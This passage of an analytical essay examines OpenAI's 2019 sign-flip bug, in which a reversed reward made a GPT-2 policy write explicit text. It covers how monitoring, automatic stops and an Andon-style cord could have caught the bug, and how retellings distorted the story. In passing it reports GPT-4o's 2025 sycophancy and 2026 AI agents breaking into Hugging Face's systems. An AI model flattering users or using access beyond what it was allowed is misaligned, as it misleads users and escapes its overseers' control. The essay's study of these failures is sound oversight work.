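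Sad text didn't score as low as sexually explicit text because labelers sometimes chose it. When all four continuations were gloomy, the labeler still had to choose one, and each such choice raised the score of gloomy text. Labelers also often disagreed about mood, which kept the differences in score small. A gap of 1 point means that labelers prefer the happier of two texts 73% of the time, while a gap of 4 points means they prefer it 98% of the time.

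Labelers can apply a ban more consistently than they can judge mood, so the ban on explicit text probably produced a wide gap even if no labeler felt strongly about such text. Scale AI's quality checks may have widened the gap. The company mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and it dropped freelancers who did badly on them. When a question had one explicit option, labelers could at least have agreed to rule that option out.

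The reward model may have been trained on few explicit examples. If 0.5% of the reference model's continuations were explicit, 5,000 comparisons of four texts each would contain about 100 of them, and training went through the data only once. But the reward model started as a copy of GPT-2, which had already been trained on a great many novels and could presumably distinguish love scenes from other text. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples, and suggest that this ability may explain why the style tasks needed so little data.

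If the faulty run used the earlier ratings from 1 to 10, labelers could have given explicit text a 1. The reward model would then have learned more directly to score explicit text low, but the gap between explicit and very sad text might have been smaller, because labelers could have given very sad text a 2.

### An invented example

Suppose every continuation is happy, neutral, sad or explicit, with the invented shares and scores below. The last two columns show the results of the optimal-policy formula with β = 0.5, first for the intended reward and then for the reversed one.

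| Kind of text | Share under the reference model | Score | Share under the intended optimum | Share under the reversed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 30% | +1 | 81% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | 50% | 0 | 18% | 3% |
| Sad | 19.5% | −1 | 1% | 8.5% |
| Explicit | 0.5% | −4 | less than 0.0001% | 88% |

The reference model writes sad text 39 times as often as explicit text. The reversed reward multiplies the share of sad text by e², or about 7, and the share of explicit text by e⁸, or about 3,000, before rescaling. Explicit text therefore ends up about ten times as common as sad text. Because the multiplier grows exponentially as the score falls, a rare kind of text with a very low score can overtake a common kind with a fairly low one.

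The result depends on the scores and on β. If explicit text scored −2 instead of −4, the reversed optimum would be 64% sad and 12% explicit. If its score stayed at −4 but β rose to 2, neutral text would remain the most common and explicit text would make up less than 4%. For the policy to write nothing but explicit text, as OpenAI reported, that text must have scored well below sad text, and the KL penalty must have been too weak to offset the difference.

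### What a distance of 10 nats allows

In the finished sentiment experiments, the policy could move an average of 10 nats from the reference model. Suppose a policy writes only one kind of text, which makes up a share p of the reference model's output, and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions. Every continuation of that kind becomes 1/p times as likely, so the distance is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

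This equals 10 when p is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. With a budget of 10 nats, the fine-tuned model can therefore always write a kind of text that the reference model writes about once in 22,000 attempts.

If explicit text had a share of 0.5%, restricting the output to it would use only 5.3 nats. The policy could use the other 4.7 to narrow its output further, to the lowest-scoring 1 in 110 of the explicit continuations.

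The target was an average over many excerpts, which may help explain why even innocuous excerpts led to explicit text. Suppose the reference model writes explicit text in one in ten continuations of a love scene, but in only one in a million continuations of the police station scene. Always writing explicit text would mean a divergence from the reference model of 2.3 nats for the love scene and 13.8 for the police station scene. If half the excerpts were like the love scene and half like the police station scene, the average would be about 8 nats, still within the target. At a β of 0.15, the 13.8 nats would reduce the reward by 2.1 points. With the scores from the invented example, explicit text would still earn a higher net reward than sad text in the police station scene.

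The policy also has to sample explicit text before training can reinforce it. If 0.5% of the untrained policy's continuations were explicit, the first batch of 1,024 would contain about five. If only 1 in 22,000 were explicit, one would appear about every 21 batches, giving training very little to reinforce. OpenAI's remark that the model learned "quickly" is therefore weak evidence that explicit text was much more common in the untrained policy's output than the 10-nat limit required.

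### Why not other offensive text?

Slurs and cruel insults fell under the same rule and should have scored very low too, yet OpenAI mentions only sexual content.

One possible reason is that the reference model wrote explicit text more often. If two kinds of text have the same score, the optimal-policy formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. For example, if explicit text was three times as common as hateful text under the reference model and scored the same, the reversed optimum would contain three explicit passages for every hateful one. Explicit text would then be a clear majority of the two, but far from all of it.

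A small difference in score has a much larger effect. If explicit text scored one point lower than hateful text, it would gain a further factor of 7 at a β of 0.5, or nearly 800 at a β of 0.15. The labelers could easily have produced such a difference. Most people recognize a sex scene, but whether a line is offensive depends on the reader and the context. Villains in novels often insult and threaten people, and a labeler might mark such a line as unhappy without treating it as forbidden. An outsider might be able to use the labels OpenAI released to check whether labelers rejected explicit text more consistently than hateful text.

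PPO could also have amplified early differences in how often each kind of forbidden text appeared. The kind that appears first gets reinforced first, and the policy then samples more of it and less of everything else.

### What was in BookCorpus?

If explicit text did have a head start, the likeliest source is BookCorpus, the fiction collection behind both the reference model and the excerpts.

*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the collection, which consists of free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. The researchers who assembled the collection listed 2,865 romances among its 11,038 books, about a quarter of the total and nearly twice the number of fantasy novels. Bandy and Vincent found that thousands of the books were duplicates, and that romance took up a larger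 share than in a 2020 remake of the collection. They suggest this reflects the self-publishing market, where authors find "kinky" romance especially lucrative. One novel they found opens with a warning that it is for adults and may contain explicit sex. They write that a model trained on many such books would be prone to generating pornographic text.

The researchers counted 984,028 sentences containing a word from a common list of obscenities, about 1.3% of the collection's 74 million sentences. They didn't measure how much of the collection is explicit, and the count isn't a substitute because the matching sentences they read ranged from mild swearing to pornographic dialogue and hateful slurs. A love scene can also be explicit without using any word on the list.

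In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) ran 100,000 random sentences from the collection through Perspective API, an automatic classifier of abusive language. It rated 9.1% of them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a conversation, so the figure doesn't separate sexual text from insults. Of the two examples the paper prints, one is a string of insults and the other describes a rapist.

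An estimated 4.4% of the documents in WebText, the web pages that GPT-2 first learned from, were sexual, 5.0% were insulting, 5.0% were hateful towards a group, and 4.2% were threatening. Sexual text was about as common there as the other kinds, so any advantage it had over them probably came from the novels.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also suggests that books are a likely source of the explicit text, though it studied a different collection. In the Pile, a large mixture of sources for training language models, it found substantially more sexual, profane and toxic content in the books than in the collection as a whole. Automatic filters also rated the books as above average in quality. An explicit passage from a novel is usually grammatical and coherent, so a penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model wouldn't discourage it for being badly written.

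Two samples in the 2019 paper show traces of romance fiction. One of the three random excerpts for the descriptiveness task has a woman kneeling behind a man with her hand on his bare back. In another sample, the untuned model continues a line of dialogue about clothing with "old-fashioned, sexy little dress". These are only two samples, but they are consistent with a model trained on a lot of romance fiction.

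The studies make it likely that the policy could readily produce explicit text. None of them compares how often novels turn explicit with how often they turn hateful or cruel, so they can't establish that the model wrote explicit text because it was more common.

### How labelers could have made it worse

In a normal run with online data collection, labelers reject text that the reward model scores too highly, and retraining steers the policy away from it. The faulty run was probably online too, but its objective was reversed. Labelers would have rejected explicit text, the retrained reward model would have scored it even lower, and the policy would therefore have produced more of it.

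Once the policy wrote only explicit text, a labeler comparing four continuations would have had to pick an explicit one despite the rule against it. The reward model learns only from differences between the scores in a comparison, so such a choice would have taught it which explicit text was least bad, but not whether explicit text was worse than clean text. If labelers picked the mildest continuation, the reversed objective would have favored the most extreme.

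Other labels would have preserved the broader lesson, because each retraining still included the labels from before the policy changed. It could also include labels from the progress checks, where the reference model usually supplied a clean option and the rule made the choice clear.

Rescaling the scores would hardly have limited the loop, because a rare kind of text adds little to their variance, which the researchers held at 1. If explicit text made up 0.5% of the reference model's output, the average score of explicit text could fall to 14 standard deviations below the mean before the rescaling stopped it.

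The KL penalty would have mattered more. With a β that adjusted itself to keep the policy at a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model, steadily lower scores would have changed which explicit text the policy wrote, but not how far it moved from that model. With a fixed β, they would also have pushed it farther away. If labelers were still rating from 1 to 10, the loop might have weakened as their scores drifted, because after reading explicit text for hours they could have started to see a mild passage as a 3.

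OpenAI doesn't describe a loop of this kind, and the result can be explained without one. A reward model trained only on the reference model's text could have given explicit text the lowest score.

### What "maximally bad" means

The paper's phrase "maximally bad output" refers only to the text that scored worst under one reward model, which had learned from people judging the mood and decency of a sentence or two of fiction. The policy also had to stay fairly close to ordinary prose, so it may not have found the worst-scoring text possible.

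The reward model's ranking differs a good deal from how most people would judge what is bad. The instructions include no criteria for truth or danger. By their wording, a cheerful lie ranks above an honest account of a funeral, and a consensual love scene ranks below a massacre described without offensive language. Bandy and Vincent point out that adult fiction does little harm to adults who choose to read it. It becomes a problem when a language model produces similar text for people who didn't ask for it.

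The training objective contained no appetite for sex or for evil, though *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* jokingly suggests one when it describes the result as an "evil AI hell-bent on making everything as horny as possible". If the rule had told labelers to reject any mention of religion instead of sexually explicit text, the same bug would probably have produced religious text.

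OpenAI's statement that the model optimized for "negative sentiment" needs a similar qualification. Under the rule, explicit text counted as strongly negative however happy its characters were, so the model's explicit text may have been cheerful. The reversed reward would have favored grimmer scenes if the reward model also scored explicit text by its mood. But the reward model would have had little chance to learn this from the reference model's output, where two explicit continuations would seldom have appeared in the same comparison.

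## Why did nobody stop the run before it finished?

The researchers were asleep, so only a program or a labeler could have stopped the run. OpenAI doesn't say which metrics its program recorded overnight. Some of the obvious metrics would have revealed the bug, but the total reward, which people usually watch first, could have looked fine.

### What the curves would have shown

The table compares a normal sentiment run with one in which the bug reversed both signs. The first two rows give the averages at the start and at the optimum for the invented example with four kinds of text and a β of 0.5.

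| Quantity | Healthy run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward that the program maximizes | Rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | Rises from −0.1 to 1.4 |
| Reward model's score before any reversal | Rises from 0.1 to 0.8 | Falls from 0.1 to −3.6 |
| How often labelers prefer the policy to the reference model | Rises from 50% to about 88% | Falls from 50% to nearly 0% |

The total reward rises in both runs because the policy learns whatever the program rewards. It rises further in the faulty run, where explicit text's score of −4 becomes a reward of 4, more than any happy text could earn. A researcher who remembered how earlier runs had ended might have found that suspicious, but an alarm for falling reward would not have gone off.

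This assumes that the program recorded the reversed quantity. In the hypothetical program with the missing minus sign, training minimizes the recorded total, so the curve would have fallen from the start.

Even when the code is correct, a rising reward is weak evidence that a model is improving. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies against one reward model with different KL penalties. As optimization increased, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, calls this the recurring pattern of RLHF runs.

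### Signals that would have exposed the fault

The reward model's score was a better signal. The reference model's text averaged 0, so a policy learning to write happier text should score above 0. A program could have halted the run when the average fell below −2, for example. A threshold just under 0 would have been too strict, because the fixed score of −1 for continuations without a well-placed period could put a run without the bug below 0 at first. The signal would have failed if the bug reversed the score before the program recorded it.

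Samples don't have that weakness, because a sign error doesn't make explicit text look normal. The program generated about a thousand continuations per batch on the style tasks, so printing ten of them would have taken almost no extra computation. Once one continuation in ten was explicit, ten samples would have had a 65% chance of including at least one. Somebody would have had to read them, but a filter for obscene words could have worked without a reader if the researchers had anticipated this kind of failure.

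The third signal came from progress checks. In online runs, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers at a constant rate to compare the policy's text with the reference model's. In the faulty run, labelers following their instructions would nearly always have picked the reference model's text, so a handful of answers would have been enough to reveal a problem. For example, a policy exactly as good as the reference model would win 2 or fewer of 20 comparisons only about once in 5,000 times.

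If the run was online, as seems likely, labelers were probably sending in these answers while the policy got worse. Nobody has said whether a person or a program was watching the win rate. Ziegler and colleagues mention using the answers to estimate progress and to retrain the reward model, neither of which requires an alarm.

Scale AI's quality checks would probably have missed the problem because they tested the labelers rather than the model being trained. The test questions used text from the reference model, and a labeler who kept rejecting explicit text would still have passed.

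### How online collection got in the way

Because labels took half an hour to arrive, the win rate always reflected an earlier version of the policy. But the run lasted most of the night, so a warning based on it could still have saved hours of computing, even half an hour late.

The researchers' debugging method was a bigger obstacle. With all the components running together, they could often debug an online job only by switching briefly to offline work, such as training a reward model by itself. That wouldn't have revealed this bug, because the mistake was in how the rest of the program used the reward model's score. Trained alone, the reward model would have correctly ranked happy text above explicit text.

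Online quality control had a similar delay. By the time the system identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's answers. The researchers were used to learning about such problems after a run had finished, sometimes long after.

The labelers also had no obvious way to complain. Scale AI sent the program only the number of the continuation the labeler chose. A labeler who objected to all four still had to pick one, unless Scale AI offered another way to object that the researchers don't mention.

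The online training program paused when labels were late, so the run would have halted if every labeler had refused to answer. One labeler's refusal would have achieved little, since others could have answered the same questions.

### How the Andon cord works at Toyota

OpenAI compared letting labelers stop a run to Toyota's Andon cord, but the comparison is inexact because pulling the cord doesn't usually stop the line at once.

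At Toyota, an *andon* is a lit sign that shows where there is a problem. Toyota UK's *Andon* explains that every worker may stop production over a threat to quality, and the company told a reader that the andon cord is also an alert. Pulling it calls the team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time.

Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) explains that when a worker pulls the rope, a lamp lights up and the line keeps moving to a fixed position while the supervisor hurries over. Another Lean Blog post (2026) calls the cord "a call for help with a built-in response time", which works only if a team leader is close by and free to come.

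No researcher was awake to act as team leader on the night of the faulty run, so a faithful copy of Toyota's system would have needed a rule for when nobody answered. For example, a labeler's complaint could page a researcher and start a 30-minute timer. If the researcher didn't cancel it in time, the program would save the policy and pause training. Stopping a run by mistake would leave computers idle and labelers waiting, but the researchers could resume from the saved copy.

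### Could labelers have used one?

A cord that let labelers stop training would have suited this fault unusually well, because it was easier to recognize than most. The labelers' instructions singled out explicit text as unacceptable, and by the end the policy was producing nothing else.

In a run with 5,000 comparisons, labelers see at most 20,000 of the policy's 2 million continuations, or 1%, and each labeler sees only a fraction of those. If one continuation in a thousand were seriously wrong, a typical labeler might see one or two and not be concerned.

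Labelers also don't know what the researchers intend. Their job is to reject bad text, so seeing some doesn't mean anything has broken. A labeler in the faulty run could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was showing explicit text on purpose, to teach the model to avoid it. Labelers wouldn't have stopped the summarization runs either, because they preferred the copying that bothered the researchers.

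False alarms would have been common if a single complaint could stop a run. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 0.5% of the reference model's continuations are explicit. About 2% of comparisons would then contain at least one explicit continuation, or about 100 comparisons in a healthy run of 5,000. Stopping the run each time would make the system unusable.

It would help if the program paused whenever labelers had flagged 10 of the last 50 comparisons. This would almost never happen if they flagged 2% of comparisons. Once a tenth of the policy's text was explicit, about a third of comparisons would contain some, and the program would pause quickly. At the roughly 2,000 labels an hour estimated earlier, 50 labels take about a minute and a half.

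Toyota limits the disruption false alarms cause. According to Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), the company expects workers to pull the cord even when they only suspect a problem. This is practical because the team leader usually solves the problem before the line has to stop.

OpenAI's accounts mention only the cord, but Toyota's wider principle, *jidoka*, also includes machines that detect a fault and stop themselves, so that nobody has to watch them. Toyota traces the idea to its founder's father, Sakichi Toyoda, who in 1896 developed a loom that stopped when a thread broke. An automatic stop would have suited an overnight run better than a cord. The program could have paused itself when the policy's win rate fell far below 50%, without waiting for a labeler to decide that something was wrong.

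### Two cheap checks

The researchers could also have caught the error with a simple check before the run began. They could have passed a known good text and a known bad one through the code that computes the total reward, and started training only if the good one received the higher reward. The KL term is zero at the start of training, so in the invented example the happy text should receive 1 and the explicit text −4. With the reward reversed, they would receive −1 and 4.

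The check has to use the final reward. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test on their reward models in 2020, pairing human-written summaries with versions in which the people had swapped roles. Their larger model chose the original 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%. Such results are good evidence about a reward model, but the reward model in the faulty run was working and would have passed this test.

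Even a test of the total reward would miss the error in the invented program with the lost minus sign. That program still gives the happy text a higher total than the explicit one, but training then minimizes the total. A second check should therefore test what the policy learns. OpenAI already had an Amazon review classifier it could use for this. After each refactor, the researchers could have trained the small model briefly against that classifier and then scored the model's text separately. A correct program would make the text more positive, and either invented bug would make it less positive.

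The run can be short, since only the direction matters, and it needs no human labels. But it would miss a bug in code that only the human-label runs used. OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran either check before the faulty run or adopted one later.

### What changed in 2020

Six of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper also worked on the 2020 summarization paper, in which Stiennon and colleagues carried out the plan to replace online collection with large batches.

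Batching makes a sign flip easier to find, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains and a researcher has fewer changing components to check. But it doesn't help labelers interrupt the flip, since they see the policy's new text only after that stage of training has ended. A labeler with an Andon cord could have stopped the next stage, but not the one that had gone wrong. Finding out late could also waste more computing time than before, as reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day.

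Communication with labelers improved a great deal. According to the appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes made video calls. They built their own labeling website, which had space for labelers to raise concerns about a question, so a labeler who saw a page of explicit text could have reported it there. They also repeated one kind of comparison in most batches to check whether labelers' standards were drifting.

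The researchers don't describe any way for a labeler to stop training, though, or any automatic stop. They made these changes after the copying problem to bring labelers' judgments closer to their own, and they don't mention the sign flip as a reason.

### When testers noticed and the release went ahead

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT, even though people had noticed that something was wrong with it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

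OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a problem that did not involve a sign error. Its early assessment is that several changes combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favorable results and went ahead. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

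OpenAI later said its 2025 decision to release the model was wrong, and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release even when the measurements look good. In 2019, the people who saw the bad text apparently had no way to act on it. The testers in 2025 could warn the people in charge, but this didn't oblige anyone to stop the release, whereas at Toyota the line stops by default once somebody pulls the cord.

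### Who can halt a run now?

OpenAI introduced something closer to Toyota's rule in 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August that year, describes automatic monitors that track a model's internal activity at every token it generates. The monitors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

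For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which means the training run or evaluation itself, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). As at Toyota, the people who respond have a limited time to show that work can continue. But a person still has to pause the run, and OpenAI doesn't say what happens if nobody answers the page.

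OpenAI's management can also halt training more broadly. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the company published the post.

The monitors add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity they cover. OpenAI requires them for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. They are designed to detect unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. The requirement wouldn't cover a model that only continued passages from novels, and explicit prose isn't among the listed concerns. Catching a repeat of the 2019 bug would still require a check on the reward or someone reading the samples.

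## How did one paragraph become a standard story about AI alignment?

More than four years passed between OpenAI's blog post and the Rational Animations video about the bug. In the meantime, people retold the story in online discussions, sometimes with details that OpenAI never reported.

### The early retellings

On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, most comments on the blog post were about practical matters, such as how to fine-tune the 774-million-parameter model and how to run such models cheaply. One commenter described the bug as a great illustration of how easily an AI can "go evil" when you're not worrying about safety.

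That commenter had already changed the story. OpenAI had reported sexually explicit text, but the commenter called it "maximally disturbing text" and said that the only people authorized to stop the run were asleep. OpenAI didn't say who had that authority, though its remark about an Andon cord implies that the labelers didn't. The commenter's charge that OpenAI wasn't worried about safety is harder to defend, at least as a description of the project, because OpenAI said its motive was to move safety techniques closer to real conversation.

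The founder of Scale AI said in the same discussion that the company was excited about the research, but didn't mention the bug or what the labelers had seen.

On LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss the risks of advanced AI, the bug became evidence for a more abstract worry about utility functions, which give each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. An AI that maximized the negative of a good utility function would seek the worst outcomes. Someone commenting on the essay "Thoughts on Human Models" quoted OpenAI's paragraph, wrote that they now took this kind of failure more seriously, and suggested adding a link to the episode in the essay.

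In 2020, a LessWrong user called Anirandis asked how likely a bug was to cause a "hyperexistential catastrophe", meaning an outcome worse than human extinction. Anirandis quoted the blog post's remark about a failed experiment with fiction as an example of exactly the type of error that could cause one, and asked whether people could still treat the probability as very small.

People who argued about the incident also changed the facts. One wrote that such a bug had already happened to "an important AI system" at a major AI company, although OpenAI had been training a copy of GPT-2 in an experiment. Another said that OpenAI had turned the system off, but the run had ended before the researchers noticed the problem. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone recalled that the bug appeared after Christiano and his colleagues had gone to sleep and that they woke up to the result. This is a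 reasonable guess, but OpenAI said only that they were asleep during training.

Readers disagreed about what it meant that the researchers were asleep. Anirandis thought it showed that they hadn't been as careful as they could have been, while another participant thought it was fine to sleep through such a low-risk run. OpenAI's paragraph doesn't describe the checks the researchers had in place, so it can't settle the disagreement.

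The quotations also got shorter. The passage that Anirandis copied ends at "maximally bad output" and omits the sentences about the sleeping researchers and the Andon cord. The commenter under "Thoughts on Human Models" kept the sleeping researchers but not the cord. Both copied the blog post instead of the paper, so neither quotation mentions that the model wrote explicit text no matter how innocuous the starting point was.

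### The video of January 2024

Jai wrote the script for the video, *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, and Writer reworked it. Robert Miles, who also makes his own videos about AI safety, narrated it. Writer posted the script on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 January 2024 and on LessWrong the next day. A podcast that reads such posts aloud made an audio version, and a futurist blog reposted the video's description on 24 January.

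The video also became teaching material. Two people have published study notes on RLHF that start with the video, then cover Hugging Face's illustrated introduction and the paper on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback. One set of notes is for the third week of a course, and the matching order suggests that both people followed the same syllabus. The notes are therefore little evidence of how widely teachers use the video, but they show that some students hear about the bug before they read anything technical about RLHF.

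Jai and Writer explain the method by turning its parts into characters. The policy is an "Apprentice", the reward model is a "Values Coach", and the reference model is a grumpy "Coherence Coach" who cares only about realistic text. Together, the two coaches form a "Megacoach", which represents the total reward. The bug turns the Values Coach into a "Dark Coach of Pure Evil".

The characters let viewers follow why a reward model alone produces gibberish, what the KL penalty is for, and how one error could reverse the coherence signal twice. Most short retellings skip the double reversal, even though it made the bug unusual.

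The script departs from OpenAI's account mainly in the parts that make it a story:

| Detail | The script | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed the code | One researcher, one night before heading home | A code refactor, with no person or time of day |
| The mistake | A typo, plausibly a deleted minus sign | A bug that reversed the signs of the reward and the KL penalty |
| The aim | A model that acts on human values, or at least OpenAI's | Four writing tasks, of which the affected one was almost certainly happy continuations |
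| The text | "Grotesque erotica" that kept getting more explicit | Sexually explicit text, with nothing about how extreme it was |
| The labelers | Scandalized people who struggle in vain to correct the model | Nothing about what they saw or felt during the run |
| The discovery | The researchers wake up the next morning and it is too late | The researchers were asleep during training and the problem came to light afterwards |
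| The aftermath | The model is soon out of action and the researchers fix the code | Nothing about what happened to the model or how the researchers fixed the bug |

Some of these additions are harmless, such as the repaired code and the scene in which the researchers wake up.

Calling the bug a typo matters more, because it suggests that one person pressed the wrong key and that more careful typing would have prevented the problem. OpenAI described a refactor, which can reverse a sign without any typo. The natural remedy for that is to test the program after each change, whoever made it.

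Jai and Writer flag the minus sign as a guess, but the script opens by stating that one researcher made a typo. Writer's introduction to the post also says, without hedging, that "flipping a single minus sign" led to the result. The YouTube description of *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* repeats the minus sign claim, so people who read only the description would take it for fact.

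According to the same description, the researchers wanted GPT-2 to be "as helpful and ethical as possible". This confuses OpenAI's long-term reason for the research with the task itself. OpenAI hoped such work would help AI systems learn about human values from conversation, but the labelers on the sentiment task were judging happiness, not ethics or helpfulness. A viewer who thinks the goal was ethical behavior will probably conclude that the bug produced an unethical model, when it produced one whose output broke a rule about fiction.

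The script goes straight from GPT-2's training on web pages to human feedback and leaves out BookCorpus, which contains many romance novels. Without that detail, the labelers' dislike of sexual content seems to explain the whole result.

Jai and Writer also describe the labelers as humans whom OpenAI kept in the loop "as a failsafe", although Ziegler and colleagues hired them to supply training data. The script never mentions the Andon cord, the only remedy OpenAI proposed, so viewers hear that human oversight failed but not that the labelers couldn't stop the training.

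### Retellings of the retelling

The day after *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the forum's summary bot posted a summary below it. The summary's key points include the claim that the error created a feedback loop in which GPT-2 wrote more and more lewd text. The scriptwriters inferred this loop, and OpenAI did not report it. The summary also concludes that the episode illustrates how hard it is to specify human values. But OpenAI attributed the behavior to a bug in the code, and the labelers' instructions had been clear enough for the policy to learn the opposite of what they asked for.

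*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, includes the bug in a section on accidents and compares it to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which the survey attributes to a missing hyphen. It describes OpenAI's mistake as "changing a plus to a minus". This is the third version of the typo, after the unspecified slip and the deleted minus sign, and it has no more support in OpenAI's account than the others. The survey also places the mistake in "GPT-2 training", not in the later fine-tuning.

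The survey quotes OpenAI's sentence about the sleeping researchers but, like the earlier quotations, stops before the mention of the Andon cord. It also leaves out the KL penalty. It reports that the model wrote fluent offensive text "instead of producing gibberish" but doesn't explain why anyone would have expected gibberish.

In their video, Jai and Writer present the episode as a case of misalignment. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts it as an accident, in which people or systems cause harm without realizing it, and reserves "misalignment" for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. Much of the difference comes from these definitions.

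### Why people kept telling it

Nobody seems to have studied why this story spread, but several of its features probably helped.

The people who made the mistake described it themselves, whereas many stories about strange AI behavior reach the public second-hand. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way* that such stories mostly circulate as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes and that researchers seldom document them formally. They gathered 26 stories, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved, and sometimes contacted the researchers behind the others for details. Anyone who wanted to check the sign-flip story could read OpenAI's blog post. The passage was also short enough to paste whole into a comment, and people on LessWrong pasted nearly all of it.

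The cause of the bug is easy to explain. "Someone flipped a sign" is enough for a listener who has never heard of a reward model. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, usually takes longer to explain because the listener has to understand the task, the scoring rule and the loophole between them. Dharna and colleagues describe the pattern as machine learning giving people what they asked for but not what they wanted. In the sign-flip run, the program rewarded the opposite of what the researchers wanted and the policy learned it, so there was no loophole to explain. The KL penalty takes longer to explain, which may be why short versions of the story omit it.

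The result was also funny, and nobody outside the project appears to have been harmed. People may favor funny stories when they choose which AI stories to pass on. In the Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's post, the developer of an AI writing tool described a similar preference, remarking that people choosing between machine-written texts sometimes prefer the funniest one to the best one. The tool's most popular text on Reddit was a story about a *Game of Thrones* character and a brothel.

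The joke was ironic because the researchers were interested in safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one of them recalls trying the method on language models with Alec Radford in mid-2017, using an older kind of neural network, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, hoping to start with RLHF and move on to debate, and in 2018 he began building the larger team that finished the 2019 project. LessWrong readers knew some of these names, and one retelling there calls the team "Christiano et al". Those readers would have found it easier to dismiss a story about careless outsiders than one about people who shared their concerns.

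The gaps in OpenAI's account may have helped as well. The paragraph includes a cause, a result and a team that slept through everything, but nobody in it changes the code, reads the first sample or decides what to do next. Anyone telling it as a story has to invent those moments, and different people invented similar ones. A LessWrong comment described the researchers waking up to the result more than three years before the video did, and OpenAI turns the system off in both the 2020 thread and the script. Jai and Writer didn't necessarily take these details from LessWrong, since a story about a machine that goes wrong overnight almost needs a morning when somebody switches it off.

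The story was slow to spread, even though OpenAI's September 2019 post already contained the source, the cause and the joke. Most of the programmers who discussed the post on Hacker News were more interested in running the model. The 2020 argument on LessWrong gave the bug a larger meaning, and the video later added characters and a title. By the time the video came out, ChatGPT had also made many more people curious about how companies train language models.

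### Did the joke get in the way?

Some viewers thought the comedy hid the message. A user named mozz shared the video on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, and praised its execution. In several replies, users recommended models that would write erotica, and mozz remarked ironically that this was apparently what people had taken from a video about AI safety. Another user wrote that only businesses and parents really worry about a lewd AI, and that it was probably a plus for everyone else.

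In response, mozz agreed that the world wouldn't end if ChatGPT talked about sex. The problem, in mozz's view, is that developers can easily release a capable system but can't easily be sure it will do exactly what they want. Teaching a model to avoid one subject is useful practice because success and failure are easy to recognize. This defends the example better than the script does, and it doesn't depend on explicit text being harmful.

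One Lemmy user mocked the video's title as clickbait, then softened after learning that Miles was involved, but regretted that decent videos have to use such titles. The user mozz, who thought the channel was Miles's own, guessed that Miles had tried explaining the problem plainly for years and now wanted a larger audience.

LessWrong readers were also divided. Judging from the comments, one called the video "a major messaging miss" and thought people wouldn't get its intended message. Someone less concerned replied that the comments were a mix of jokes and decent points, with some people pursuing their own quarrels. Another reader noticed that the discussion had quickly turned to whether lewdness is bad, but still thought the video did a very good job because it tied the theory of misalignment to a real event.

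All of this comes from a few people who chose to comment. Viewers who understood the point had less reason to write anything, and those who joked about an erotic chatbot may still remember why the model became one. Nobody appears to have tested what people learned from the video.

The script does give critics some grounds for complaint, though. Most of its jokes are about sex, and it spends far more time on how depraved the model became than on how anyone could have caught the error. It leaves out the Andon cord and suggests no other check, so viewers don't learn what OpenAI should have done differently.

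Another objection was that the harm was trivial. One LessWrong commenter wrote that it amounted to "some annoyed content moderators" and that releasing the model would at worst have scandalized a few people, which they sarcastically ranked as worse than a mining accident that kills miners. The commenter embellished the annoyed moderators, since the labelers weren't moderating content and OpenAI never reported how they felt. But the known damage was small, and Jai and Writer don't dispute that. They call GPT-2 "relatively primitive", treat the lewd model as a lucky escape, and warn about what a similar mistake could do in a more capable system.

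## Would the same mistake matter more in a more capable system?

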